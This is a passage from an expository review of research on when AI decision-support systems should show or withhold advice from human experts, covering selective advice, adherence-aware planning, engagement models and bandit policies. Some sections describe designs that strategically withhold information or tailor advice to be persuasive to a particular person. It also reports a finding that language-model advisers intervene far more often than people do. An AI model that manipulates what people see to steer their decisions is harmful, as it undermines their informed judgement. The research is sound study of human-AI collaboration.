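Suppose the model would contradict an expert's first answer on a two-option case. Let $r$ be the probability that the model is right, $a$ the probability that the expert accepts its answer, and $\alpha$ the cost of reconsidering, as a fraction of the cost of a wrong decision. Accepting the advice corrects an error with probability $r$ and creates one with probability $1-r$. Their objective then implies that the system should show the advice only if

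$$a\,(2r-1) > \alpha$$

If the model is right with probability 0.8 and the expert accepts its advice with probability 0.6, showing the advice adds an expected 0.36 correct decisions. The advice is worth showing if the burden of reconsidering is less than about a third of the harm of an error. At $\alpha = 1$, the system should never contradict the expert.

Advice that raises accuracy may not be worth showing if it imposes even a small burden. The doctor in the earlier example disagrees with the model on 35 of every 100 hip scans, and seeing its advice leads her to 1.5 more correct decisions. She therefore reconsiders about 23 scans for each additional correct diagnosis. The formula would overestimate the value of the advice by about a factor of two because it uses a single acceptance probability, whereas this doctor accepts wrong advice more readily than right advice.

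TeamRules gives its advice as short if-then rules. During training, it searches for rules that correct the expert's errors in cases where the expert is likely to accept them. It stays silent when no rule applies or when the expert would probably reject the advice. Wolczynski and colleagues tested it on simulated experts, including a set who made loan decisions. These are the error rates when reconsidering costs nothing:

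| Simulated expert | Alone | With TeamRules | With accuracy-trained rules shown on every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts advice only where their own judgement is weak | 22.9% | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| Usually accepts advice where their own judgement is weak | 22.9% | 21.1% | 24.1% |
| Accepts advice only where their own judgement is strong | 22.0% | 22.0% | 41.2% |

Selective advice helps here by protecting experts from their own poor judgement about when to accept it. An expert who judges advice perfectly does slightly better seeing all of it. For the middle expert, whom Wolczynski and colleagues consider the most realistic, TeamRules removes less than a tenth of the errors. These simulations also gave the system perfect information about which advice each expert would accept. The simulated experts' willingness to accept advice didn't depend on how often they received it, so a scarcity effect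 could not appear.

The same three researchers extended the method in *The Value of AI Advice* (2024), which also accounts for how the AI's stated confidence affects whether the expert accepts its advice. The system learns to give advice that is both accurate and convincing to a particular expert. A model with lower overall accuracy can be the better adviser if it does well on the cases the expert handles poorly. The expert's expected reaction now shapes the recommendations as well as the choice to show them, which gives up the separation that Noti and Chen wanted.

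### How people interpret silence

When a policy chooses carefully when to show advice, the absence of advice is informative. In Noti and Chen's experiment, people's first answers were at least as accurate as the algorithm's in 62.5% of all cases, but in about 79% of the cases where the policy showed no advice. The absence of advice could not distort the current answer because that answer was already final. In a system that normally shows advice from the start, the advice is missing while the person is still deciding, and they may try to guess why.

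Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested what people should be told when an AI system is uncertain and defers to their judgement. They asked 198 participants whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras contained an animal. The AI system had deferred on all 80 photographs. For each one, participants saw the AI's prediction, a notice that it had deferred, both, or neither.

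Participants were right 58.4% of the time when they saw neither the prediction nor the notice. The notice alone raised this to 61.9%. Accuracy calculated from the published averages was about 56% with the prediction alone and about 59% with both. Bondi and colleagues suspect that the notice warned people that a photograph was difficult and made them concentrate, but they didn't measure how long people looked.

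The harm from the predictions fits the basic rule for showing advice. Bondi and colleagues had chosen photographs on which the AI was right half the time. When it was right, people alone were right in 66% of cases, so its prediction could correct only the remaining 34%. When it was wrong, people alone were right in 51% of cases, and its prediction could turn those correct answers into errors. The accuracy changes imply that people accepted right and wrong predictions at similar rates, roughly 15% and 17%. The researchers doubt that their specific results will hold for other datasets or for experts.

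A later experiment with clinicians supports that doubt. For *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) recruited 259 clinicians who treat acute respiratory failure. The AI scored each patient separately for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, which can occur together. After three cases without AI, one group saw every score. For the other group, the system replaced the wrong scores, and a few correct ones, with a message that the model deferred to the clinician. This group had to confirm that the message expressed no opinion about the diagnosis before continuing.

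| Treatment decisions on the conditions with potentially harmful scores | No AI | Scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatment (share of patients without the condition) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatment (share of patients with the condition) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the scores brought unnecessary treatment back to its normal level, but missed treatments stayed as common as when clinicians saw the wrong scores. Many clinicians seem to have taken "the model defers to you" as a hint that the condition was absent. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that diagnoses shown with a score came to mind more easily than those without one. This could help explain the contrast with the wildlife study, where each photograph involved a single question, with no other scores to distract from it.

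The fall in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments was. The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold, so a real policy would make more mistakes. Among clinicians who had never used AI decision support in practice, the rate of missed treatments was 13 percentage points higher when scores were withheld than when they worked without AI. Among those who had used it, the increase was 2 points. This difference suggests that training might help, but the analysis was exploratory, and the two groups also differed in age and profession.

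These results undermine a common way of testing selective advice, which combines old records of unaided decisions with AI predictions and assumes that people decide as usual when no advice appears. Whether this assumption holds also affects when to show advice. In the earlier example, showing the model's advice on wrist scans lowered the doctor's accuracy by 4.5 points. If she took the absence of advice to mean "no fracture", and this lowered her accuracy by 5 points, hiding the advice would leave her slightly less accurate than showing it.

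Advisers built on language models, by contrast, have so far rarely stayed silent. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026), language models and people monitored students' reasoning on brain teasers and chose when to step in. The models' intervention rate was 0.94, compared with 0.74 for people. The models typically stepped in about a quarter of the way through, while people waited until about three quarters. When given fuller context about the student's work, the models' rate fell to 0.71, compared with 0.79 for people in the same condition.

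## Whether withholding information can ever beat full disclosure

A selective policy appears to give people less information than constant advice does, which ought to be a handicap. A classical result in decision theory, which goes back to the statistician David Blackwell in the 1950s, is that a rational person who knows how reliable a signal is cannot do worse, on average, by receiving it free. The reason is that she can always ignore it. If $u(a,y)$ is the value of action $a$ when the truth is $y$, and $s$ is the signal, then

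$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,y)\mid s]\big]\;\ge\;\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,y)]$$

On the right, she picks one action for every case, while on the left she can change her action with the signal, or pick the same one every time if that is best.

If the doctor in the earlier example had known that the model was right in only 40% of their disagreements on wrist scans, she would have kept her own answers there, and seeing the advice would have done no harm. Withholding information can therefore beat full disclosure only if some condition of the classical result fails.

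### When the result fails

People may misjudge how reliable the advice is. Suppose a doctor working alone is right 80% of the time. She believes a model is right 95% of the time, but it is right only 60% of the time. She follows it on every case, and her accuracy drops to 60%. Hiding the advice would restore her accuracy to 80%, but so would telling her the true figure, if she believed it.

Advice can also reduce effort. A fact-checker might be right 90% of the time if she searches for five minutes, and half the time if she guesses. If an AI that is right 85% of the time gives her an answer, she may decide that five more percentage points of accuracy are not worth the search. Her choice is rational because the search takes her own time while the errors harm other people, but it lowers accuracy from 90% to 85%.

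Reading advice takes attention. A nurse who spends 30 seconds on each of 100 alerts loses 50 minutes of her shift. If only two alerts change what she does, she might have done more good by spending that time with patients.

Finally, the designer and the user may have different aims. *Bayesian persuasion*, which Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced in 2011, is the theory of what to reveal in this situation. A sender commits to a rule for releasing information. The receiver knows the rule, updates her beliefs correctly and then acts in her own interest.

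For example, a hospital might want as many scans as possible, while its doctor scans only patients who are at least 50% likely to have a condition. Of every 100 patients, 20 have it, and the hospital's software can identify them. Under full disclosure, the doctor scans those 20. With no disclosure she scans no one, because each patient has only a 20% chance of being ill. If the software flags all 20 ill patients and a random 20 healthy ones, each flagged patient has a 50% chance of being ill, so she scans all 40. By withholding which flagged patients are ill, the hospital gets twice as many scans as under full disclosure, even though the doctor interprets every flag correctly.

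The theory depends on how the receiver interprets the signal. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) studies algorithms that reveal only some features of a case and concludes that the best design depends on how people interpret what they see.

### Measuring accuracy at each level of AI confidence

A designer who only wants accurate decisions can use the same mathematics to find out whether people would do better with less information. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, do this without modelling how people think. Their method works for questions with two possible answers, such as whether a statement is true:

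1. Calibrate the AI, so that 70% of the statements to which it gives a probability of 0.7 are true.
2. Show people the probability $x$ on every case, and measure $V(x)$, the share of cases they get right at each value of $x$.
3. Compare $V(x)$ with $\max\{x,1-x\}$, the accuracy of simply following the AI. Where people do worse, automate the decision.
4. On the remaining cases, use the shape of $V$ to decide how much to reveal.

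Hiding the difference between two probabilities amounts to showing their average. Suppose people are right 70% of the time when they see 0.3 and also when they see 0.7. If the two are equally common, hiding which one applies is equivalent to showing 0.5. If people are right 62% of the time at 0.5, hiding the difference lowers accuracy by 8 points. If they work much harder when the AI seems unsure, and are right 75% of the time at 0.5, hiding it raises accuracy by 5 points. Full disclosure is best when $V$, people's accuracy as a function of the probability they see, is convex (curved upward like a bowl), because averaging then never raises accuracy.

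Complete silence is the extreme case. Someone who sees no probability but knows what share of the statements are true should do about as well as if the AI had shown that share. The designer can therefore predict the effect of silence from data in which people saw every probability. The whole problem is to choose the distribution $G$ of displayed probabilities that maximises

$$\int_0^1 \max\{V(x),\,x,\,1-x\}\,dG(x)$$

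where the designer can form $G$ only by merging the AI's own probabilities. A rational person with correct beliefs would never do worse than the AI's probability alone allows, so automation would gain nothing.

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the displayed probability, so they would do equally well with a definite 0.7 and with a signal that could mean either 0.5 or 0.9.

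### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on statements drawn from Wikipedia, about 65% of which were true. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, supplied the probabilities without internet access and was right 73.3% of the time. Participants could search the web. The researchers told them the probabilities were calibrated and showed them the right answer after each statement.

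In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's probability that the statement was true. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI alone, but results differed greatly with the AI's probability. When it was 0.5, people were right 62% of the time. When it was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they would have done better by following the AI. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when the probability was 0.5.

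The estimated $V$ was approximately convex, so the best policy was to automate the confident cases and disclose the exact probability on the rest. In the second stage, 2,000 new participants judged 40 statements each, eight under each of five policies:

| Policy | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| Person decides every case, no AI probability | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| Person decides every case, sees the exact probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
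| Person decides every case, sees one of three levels | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, person gets no case-by-case probability on the rest | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, person sees the exact probability on the rest | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

The times average over all statements and count automated ones as zero.

When people made every decision, seeing the AI's probability raised their accuracy by about 3.5 points. Once the AI decided the cases it was confident about, showing its probability on the rest added only 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant. People do about equally well across the middle range, so it matters little whether they see 0.45 or 0.6. The probability is informative when the AI is confident, and the AI was already deciding those cases.

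The participants gave the AI's predictions too little influence mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would add 1.7 percentage points of accuracy, while correcting the weight people gave to the AI would add only 0.1. Exaggerating the AI's confidence to compensate would not work for long. The researchers calculate that accuracy would reach 74.7% if people took the exaggerated figures at face value, but 73.3% once people learned to discount them, slightly below the 73.5% for unexaggerated figures.

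People made less effort, but this did little damage because it barely changed the quality of their own judgement. Reduced effort can matter more in other settings. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2022 field experiment by Dell'Acqua in which more precise AI predictions cut recruiters' effort by nearly 40% and a less precise AI led to better decisions.

The method's predictions from the first stage were within 1.6 points of the measured accuracy for all five policies. The largest error was for silence without automation, where people did better than predicted, probably because statements the AI is confident about are also easier for people. The method therefore overestimated the benefit of disclosure in that setting, predicting 6.2 points when the measured benefit was 3.5.

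The three-level policy matched full disclosure, and simpler signals can sometimes do better. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) propose merging AI predictions into fewer levels to offset people's biases. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Dreyfuss and Hoong found that a two-level signal beat full disclosure when people had no information that the AI lacked. Automation would have done better still, so the coarser signal is useful there only if a person has to decide.

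### Recommendations that are costly to reject

A recommendation can change what people want as well as what they believe. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a judge who fears blame if she releases a defendant against an algorithm's recommendation and the defendant then commits a crime. Let $c_I$ be the cost of detaining someone needlessly, $c_{II}$ the cost of releasing someone who offends or misses court, and $\Delta$ the extra cost to the judge if the algorithm had recommended detention. After such a recommendation, she releases the defendant only if the risk is at most

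$$\frac{c_I}{c_I+c_{II}+\Delta}$$

If both errors carry a loss of 1 and there is no blame, the judge detains defendants whose risk is above 50%. If blame adds a loss of 2 to a wrongful release, that threshold falls to 25%, so she detains a defendant with a 40% risk even though release has the lower expected loss to society. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that without blame, any correctly interpreted recommendation leaves decisions at least as good as before, but that with blame, every possible rule for giving recommendations is worse than giving none in some situations.

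One remedy is to withhold risk scores near the threshold. In one of their examples, the judge and the algorithm each see half of the evidence, and the algorithm's scores run from 25% to 75%. With a blame cost of 2, the example gives these error rates:

| What the judge sees | Fears blame? | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| No scores | No | 37.5% |
| All scores | No | 33.3% |
| All scores | Yes | 35.4% |
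| Only scores below 40% or above 60% | Yes | 34.0% |

A judge learns almost nothing about a defendant from a score of 51%, but the score is enough to make her afraid to release them. Hiding the score loses little information and lets her use her own evidence.

This argument is purely theoretical, and it requires the judge to read a missing score as a risk of about 50%. Many clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment seem to have read it as reassurance instead. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024), a later paper, avoids such assumptions about motives. It describes people's responses by whether they comply with a recommendation and what they would decide without one. A reliance model estimates these same quantities.

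### Accurate predictions and mistaken beliefs

An accurate prediction can harm even an unbiased person with no fear of blame if she is wrong about the data behind it. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts a cancer patient will live two months. Heavy treatment might help this patient if the patients in the training data had minimal treatment, but palliative care may be kinder if they had the heaviest treatment available.

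Nyberg and colleagues simulated a doctor who reasons perfectly from her beliefs and chooses between 10 and 20 units of a drug. She gives the higher dose only if she expects it to add more than five months of life. In a simplified version with their settings, an average patient would live 4 months untreated, each unit adds a month, and past patients received 12 units on average, so the model correctly predicts 16 months of survival.

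Suppose the doctor knows the 4-month figure but wrongly believes that past patients received 25 units. She concludes that 25 units added 12 months, or 0.48 months per unit. The higher dose then seems to add only 4.8 months, so she gives the lower one, and the patient loses 10 months of life. Without the prediction, she would have kept her correct belief about the drug and given the higher dose.

The prediction helps if she makes a different mistake. If she knows that past patients received 12 units but underestimates the drug's effect, she can learn from the same 16-month prediction that each unit adds a month. The full simulations produced the same pattern, though they used artificial data and a single prediction for each doctor. Better reasoning would not have prevented the first doctor's mistake, because her premise was wrong. Nyberg and colleagues recommend disclosing more, through training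 and fuller documentation of the data.

### Why the experiments disagree

The fact-checking results seem to conflict with Noti and Chen's finding that selective advice beat constant advice. One difference is that the best fact-checking policies automated confident cases, which is impossible where a person must make every decision. Under that restriction, full disclosure had the highest predicted accuracy, and withholding advice was clearly worse in the experiment.

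The policies also used different information. Agarwal and colleagues' policies treat everyone who gets the same AI probability alike, whereas Noti and Chen's policy took each person's first answer into account. For the same defendant, it could show advice to someone whose answer was far off and not to someone else. It also alerted people when their first answer was probably wrong. The constant-advice group didn't get this signal, so the result is compatible with the classical one. A rational person would do at least as well with every estimate plus the policy's assessment of her answer. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, showing people the estimated chances that they and the AI were right worked about as well as hiding some recommendations.

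Agarwal and colleagues argue that asking for people's own assessments adds little once automation is allowed. A statistical model that combined those assessments with the AI's probabilities reached 75.3%, compared with 74.9% for their best policy. But participants gave the assessments after seeing the AI's probability, so the result is only weak evidence about the value of an independent first answer.

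The result also depends on what the policy is compared with. *Should I stay or should I show?* reports that its policy beat both full disclosure and no disclosure on benchmark datasets. The policy uses the details of each case, so it can find harmful disclosures that averaging over all cases with the same AI confidence would miss. The paper's two user studies instead compared the policy with letting people choose when to see the information. The policy did better on one task and about equally well on the other, possibly because people followed information less when it appeared automatically than when they had asked for it.

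## Planning advice across many decisions when people tire of it or ignore it

Noti and Chen, and Agarwal and colleagues, tested policies that account only for a recommendation's effect on the decision at hand. That is enough when cases are independent, as when a radiologist's reading of one scan has no effect on the next patient. But one decision often changes the situation for the next. A doctor who starts a patient on a new drug will have to adjust the dose a week later, and she may take the software's advice about the drug but not about the dose. Too many useless messages can also make a person stop reading the advice. In both situations, a good policy has to plan ahead.

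### Why ideal advice can do harm

*Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) gives a small example in which an inexperienced user chooses between left and right. Going left ends the task with a reward of 0.5. Going right leads to a second choice, where right earns 1 and left loses 1. The best route is to go right twice. Without help, the user goes left and earns 0.5. If she reached the second choice, she would pick at random and earn 0 on average.

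Now an assistant suggests the ideal route. She accepts each suggestion with probability $a$, and otherwise does what she would have done alone. With probability $1-a$ she rejects the first suggestion and earns 0.5. With probability $a$ she goes right, and then she either accepts the second suggestion and earns 1, or rejects it and earns 0 on average. Her expected reward is

$$\frac{1-a}{2}+a^2$$

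This is below 0.5 whenever $a$ lies between 0 and 1/2. The worst case is a user who accepts a quarter of the suggestions and earns about 0.44, because the assistant has led her to a place where she needs help and she ignores most of the help it offers there.

Reaching the second choice is worth $a$ to this user, because she earns 1 if she accepts the suggestion there and nothing on average if she doesn't. The assistant should suggest right only if $a$ is above 1/2. Below that, it should suggest left or stay silent.

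### Planning for a person who follows only some advice

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, developed a general method for this problem. They use a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of repeated choice in which each action affects both the present reward and the next state. The person has a baseline, which is the action $b(s)$ she would take in state $s$ without advice. When the software recommends an action $d$, she follows it with probability $a$, her adherence, and otherwise takes her baseline action. The best achievable value of being in state $s$ is then

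$$V(s)=\max_d\big[a\,Q(s,d)+(1-a)\,Q(s,b(s))\big]$$

$$Q(s,d)=r(s,d)+\lambda\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,d)\,V(s')$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $P$ gives the probability of each next state, and $\lambda$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. $Q(s,d)$ is the value of actually taking action $d$.

The best recommendation is the action with the highest $Q$, however rarely the person listens. Adherence can change which action that is, because low adherence lowers $V(s')$ for the states that the person handles badly without help. If the person's decisions have no effect on later cases, every action leads to the same future and adherence stops mattering. Acceptance rates still mattered in the earlier rule for single scans, because the doctor accepted wrong advice more readily than right advice. Here the software can identify the best action, and the person follows all its recommendations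 at the same rate.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that recommendations computed this way never leave the person worse off, on average, than her baseline, because the software can always recommend what she would have done anyway. But for any adherence strictly between 0 and 1, they can construct a task in which ideal advice does worse than no advice by any amount you choose.

Advice can leave a doctor worse off even if she follows most of it. In one of Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's examples, the algorithm recommends an unfamiliar option, such as a new treatment, which brings a small immediate gain but goes badly if the doctor then returns to her habits. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, she earns 0.5 without advice, 0.55 if she follows every recommendation, and only 0.455 if she follows each one with probability 0.9. Partial adherence can also help if the algorithm makes the later mistake. When they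 change the rewards so that the doctor's habit is the right way to continue the treatment, following half the advice earns 0.775, more than either the doctor or the algorithm earns alone.

To use the method, a designer needs to estimate adherence, and a low estimate is safer. If the person's adherence varies but never drops below the estimate, the expected result is at least as good as the plan predicted. But an estimate that is too low can lead to worse advice. In the two-choice example, a designer who assumes an adherence of 0.4 would recommend left. A user who actually follows 90% of suggestions would then earn 0.5, instead of the 0.86 she would have earned with the ideal advice.

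The harm from ignoring adherence depends on what people do without advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet simulated a machine that wears out, with an operator who never repairs it unless the software persuades them to. Ignoring adherence reduced the return by up to 13.34% compared with the best recommendations. There was no loss once adherence reached 0.88, because the advice that would be best if always followed was then also the best advice for this operator. With an operator who repairs the machine after it breaks, even without advice, the largest loss was about 4%.

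Some field evidence supports adjusting recommendations that people are likely to reject. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a study by Sun and colleagues in Alibaba's warehouses, where software recommends a box for each order. Changing the recommendation on orders where workers would probably overrule it cut non-adherence by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. But the box chosen for one order has little effect on the next order, so the study supports predicting rejection more than planning ahead.

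### Learning how often someone follows advice

*Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) adds silence to the list of actions and lets adherence depend on the state and the action recommended. It also assumes that someone who rejects a recommendation does something else, even if she would have chosen the recommended action unprompted. If she takes the right action 80% of the time alone but accepts only 60% of recommendations to take it, then in this model recommending it lowers her chance of taking it to 60%, so silence is better.

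One of their algorithms is for a designer who knows the task and the person's habits but not her adherence. It works in rounds, such as games or treatment courses:

1. Assume that the person follows every recommendation.
2. Compute the best advice under that assumption, and give it for one round.
3. Lower each adherence estimate to the highest value that is still plausible given her responses.
4. Repeat with the new estimates.

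Starting high works because greater adherence never reduces the best achievable result. An estimate that is too high makes the advice look more valuable than it is, so the algorithm tries that advice and collects the data that corrects the estimate. Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the number of rounds in which the advice falls short of the best by more than $\epsilon$ is at most of the order

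$$\frac{H^2S^2A}{\epsilon^2}$$

ignoring logarithmic factors, where $H$ is the number of decisions in a round, $S$ the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. The best comparable bound for a general-purpose method of the same type is larger by a factor of $H$.

The guarantee is weak for a single person. Chen and colleagues tested the algorithm on a version of the game Flappy Bird with 140 states, three actions and about 20 moves per round. With $\epsilon$ set to one point of score, the expression comes to roughly 24 million rounds. Learning can be far faster in practice than a worst-case bound suggests, but nobody will play enough rounds for the bound to offer reassurance.

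Assuming perfect adherence at the start is also risky for the user. When Dieckow and Murena gave their assistant wrong estimates of users' acceptance, its performance suffered most when the estimates were far too high. An algorithm that starts with this assumption makes the same error with its first users, who may leave after poor early results, before the estimates improve.

Chen and colleagues propose exploring first and planning afterwards when the designer knows neither the task nor the person. During exploration, the software gives the recommendations whose effects are most uncertain. It can then compute a policy for any penalty $\beta$ on each piece of advice. Under that policy, it gives advice only if the best advice from that point on is worth at least $\beta$ more than silence for the rest of the round. A designer who can't choose a value for $\beta$ can instead set a budget, such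 as an average of three recommendations per round. The same exploration data works for any penalty or budget. However, many recommendations given during exploration will be bad, which would be hard to justify in a hospital.

In Flappy Bird, the penalty limited advice mostly to the moments when it was useful. One simulated player chased stars and ignored walls, while another avoided walls and missed stars. With $\beta$ at 0.3, the software rarely advised the first player in the part of the map full of stars, or the second in the part full of walls.

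Dieckow and Murena's assistant needs less data because it assumes a particular form for the user's behaviour. In their simulated navigation task, landmarks attract or repel the user, and the assistant starts with a range of guesses about these preferences and about how often she accepts suggestions. After each move, it gives more weight to the guesses under which that move was likely. If the user makes a suggested move that she would probably have made anyway, the assistant learns little about how often she accepts suggestions.

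For users who accepted at most 30% of suggestions, this assistant did about as well as one that was given the true values, and much better than ideal advice. With a user who moved at random, it did no better than ideal advice. The tests used simulated users on a small artificial map, and in most tests the acceptance rate stayed fixed. In another test, acceptance decayed exponentially and the assistant could withhold suggestions. It learned to save them for critical states.

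### When useless advice lowers attention

Real users' adherence changes as they use a system, and the software can't observe their attention directly. In *When not to help*, Steyvers and Mayer model this with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which part of the state must be inferred. The user in their model moves between familiar tasks, which she always gets right, and unfamiliar ones, which she gets right 30% of the time. The hidden part of the state is her engagement $e$, the probability that she follows a recommendation. The AI in this model never errs, so following a recommendation always gives the right answer.

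After each decision, engagement changes at a rate $\eta$:

| What happened | New engagement |
|---|---|
| Advice appeared, but she would have been right anyway | $e(1-\eta)$ |
| Advice corrected an error | $e+(1-e)\eta$ |
| She ignored the advice and was wrong | $e+(1-e)\eta$ |
| No advice appeared, and she was right | $e$ |
| No advice appeared, and she was wrong | $e+(1-e)\eta$ |

When $\eta$ is 0.3, one useless recommendation lowers engagement from 0.8 to 0.56. If the next task is unfamiliar, her chance of getting it right with advice falls from 86% to 69%. The designer has to choose a penalty for unwanted advice in Chen and colleagues' model, whereas here the penalty comes from the later errors that such advice causes.

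The software tracks the type of task and whether each answer was right. It estimates engagement from this information, simulates several steps ahead with and without advice, and picks the option with the better expected total. At the default settings, 86.6% of decisions were correct under this policy, compared with 83.6% under constant advice and 65.1% with no advice. No people took part, so these results follow from the update rule, which could be wrong.

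The lead over constant advice depends heavily on the settings:

| Setting changed | Planned advice | Constant advice | No advice | Share of decisions with planned advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (defaults) | 86.6% | 83.6% | 65.1% | 50% |
| Right on 90% of familiar tasks | 82.5% | 80.6% | 60.1% | 50% |
| Right on 80% of familiar tasks | 78.2% | 78.2% | 55.1% | 100% |
| Right on 70% of familiar tasks | 76.8% | 76.8% | 50.1% | 100% |
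| Right on 70% of unfamiliar tasks | 89.4% | 88.9% | 85.0% | 50% |
| Engagement changes slowly ($\eta$ = 0.1) | 87.0% | 80.9% | 65.1% | 50% |
| Task type switches half the time | 77.1% | 76.9% | 65.3% | 49% |

When users make errors on at least a fifth of familiar tasks, the planned policy always shows advice. Withholding advice would help keep users engaged, but it would leave too many errors uncorrected.

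The default settings are also a poor test of planning. The user never errs on familiar tasks, so advice can't improve those decisions, and a policy that ignored later effects could also withhold it there. A fairer test has a user who is right on 90% of familiar tasks. Advice would improve those decisions immediately, but the planned policy withholds it so that she will listen later, and gains 1.9 points over constant advice.

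Steyvers and Mayer conclude that how often the task type switches has little effect, but the software's lead shrinks from 3 points to 0.2 when the type switches half the time instead of a tenth. A likely reason is that the software in a POMDP gets each observation after it acts. If the last task reveals nothing about the next, the software can't predict when advice will be useless. A real system that has information about the task before it advises might keep more of its lead.

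An AI that made mistakes would change the results in ways that are hard to predict. Bad advice could lead people to change right answers to wrong ones on familiar tasks, which would favour withholding advice there. But it could also lower engagement on unfamiliar tasks, which account for all of the planned policy's benefit.

The update rule assumes that only useless advice tires people. In *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026), which models apps that recommend daily treatment to patients, any recommendation can be a burden, and following one can either tire the patient further or build their confidence. These effects differ between patients, so the software has to learn them while it gives advice. It may make less demanding recommendations on some days so that the patient keeps following the treatment.

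Evidence from people also suggests that no single rule for when to show advice will suit everyone. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, the AI adviser was always right, yet people who considered themselves experts accepted less of its advice as the tasks went on. Withholding some advice at random slowed this decline, but it tended to reduce acceptance among people who rated their own expertise low. Noti and Chen's scarcity effect, in which rarer advice gets a stronger response, may therefore hold only for some users.

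The researchers attribute the difference to the repeated effort self-perceived experts must make to reconcile advice with their own judgement. Because participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right, they could tire of advice without knowing it was useless. Under Steyvers and Mayer's rule, people must know that advice was useless before they tire of it.

### When people switch the advice off

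A user who is annoyed enough can turn the system off, and then even well-timed advice can't help. Mayer and Steyvers (2025), in *A Cognitive Framework for Strategic AI Communication*, studied this with a deliberately annoying assistant. They asked 198 people to watch moving grids and pick the column that produced the most black squares, over 40 trials at four levels of difficulty. The AI was right 80% of the time. Some participants worked alone, some could request help, and others got pop-ups that made them wait six seconds before answering. The pop-ups appeared on every trial, on a random half, or on the hardest half.

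The more pop-ups people had seen recently, the more likely they were to switch the assistant off. Difficult trials made them more likely to switch it back on. Every group with AI help produced fewer correct answers per minute than the group without it, although the researchers calculate that the best possible use of the AI would have beaten working alone. People also took too much advice on easy trials and too little on hard ones. Steyvers and Mayer's simulation assumes a user is equally likely to follow advice on both, so it may overstate the benefit of saving advice for hard ones.

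Mayer (2026), in *Please Don't Turn Me Off*, reports an experiment with a similar design. The assistant gave unprompted advice on all trials, on a random subset, or on a subset chosen to complement the person, and participants could switch the advice off and on at any time. Participants could be prompted to switch the advice off when it seemed irrelevant, and they were slow to switch it back on when it would clearly have helped. The source is a conference abstract and gives no figures for how often people switched the advice off or how long they left it off.

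Those figures would matter a great deal to a planner. Suppose a recommendation improves the current decision by $\Delta$, but adds a probability $q$ that the user switches the system off for the next $n$ decisions on which advice would have been worth $g$ each. The software should show it only if

$$\Delta > q\,n\,g$$

Showing a recommendation might add 2 percentage points of accuracy now but carry a 1% risk that the user will switch the system off, when later advice would add 30 points per decision. If she leaves it off for 20 such decisions, the expected loss is 6 points, so the software should not show the recommendation. If she switches it back on after five, the expected loss is 1.5 points and the recommendation is worth showing.

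Steyvers and Mayer's update rule is optimistic about how readily users re-engage, because it raises their engagement after every unaided error. Mayer's participants recovered more slowly than they would under such a rule, and he has since added to the planner a model of when people turn advice off and on. Hospitals face a similar problem, alert fatigue, in which clinicians see so many warnings that they stop responding to them.

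## Bandit policies that learn each user's needs while advising

Noti and Chen trained their policy on thousands of other people's decisions before it advised anyone. A designer often has no such records, and even with records, a new user may differ from the people in them. The alternative is to start advising immediately and learn from the results. The usual method is a contextual bandit, which picks an action for each case, receives only that action's result as feedback, and treats cases as independent. The name comes from slot machines, which are sometimes called "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing several machines can find the one that pays best only by playing them all, including the bad ones.

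### How Modiste learns about a user

Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, applied this method in a tool called Modiste, which starts with no information about the user and builds a separate policy for each person. Every case goes through the same steps:

1. The software turns the case into a short list of numbers, its features, so that similar cases get similar numbers.
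2. For each available form of support, it estimates the probability that this user would get this case wrong. The forms might be no help, an AI's answer, or a summary of other people's answers.
3. It picks the support with the lowest estimated error, after an adjustment that favours options with little data.
4. The user answers, and immediately learns whether she was right and whether the support was right.
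5. The software adds the result to its records and updates its estimate for the support it showed.

Modiste does not require a separate estimate of how often the user accepts right and wrong advice. If she tends to accept bad advice on one kind of case, her error rate with advice will be high on those cases, and the policy will learn not to show her advice on them.

One of the two algorithms that Bhatt and colleagues tried is LinUCB, which assumes that the user's error rate is a linear function of the features. Let $x_i$ be the features of past case $i$, $a_i$ the support shown, and $\ell_i$ the result, which is 1 if the user was wrong and 0 if she was right. For each form of support $a$, the algorithm computes

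$$A_a=I+\sum_{i:\,a_i=a}x_ix_i^\top,\qquad \theta_a=A_a^{-1}\sum_{i:\,a_i=a}\ell_i\,x_i$$

and for a new case $x$ it shows the support with the lowest score

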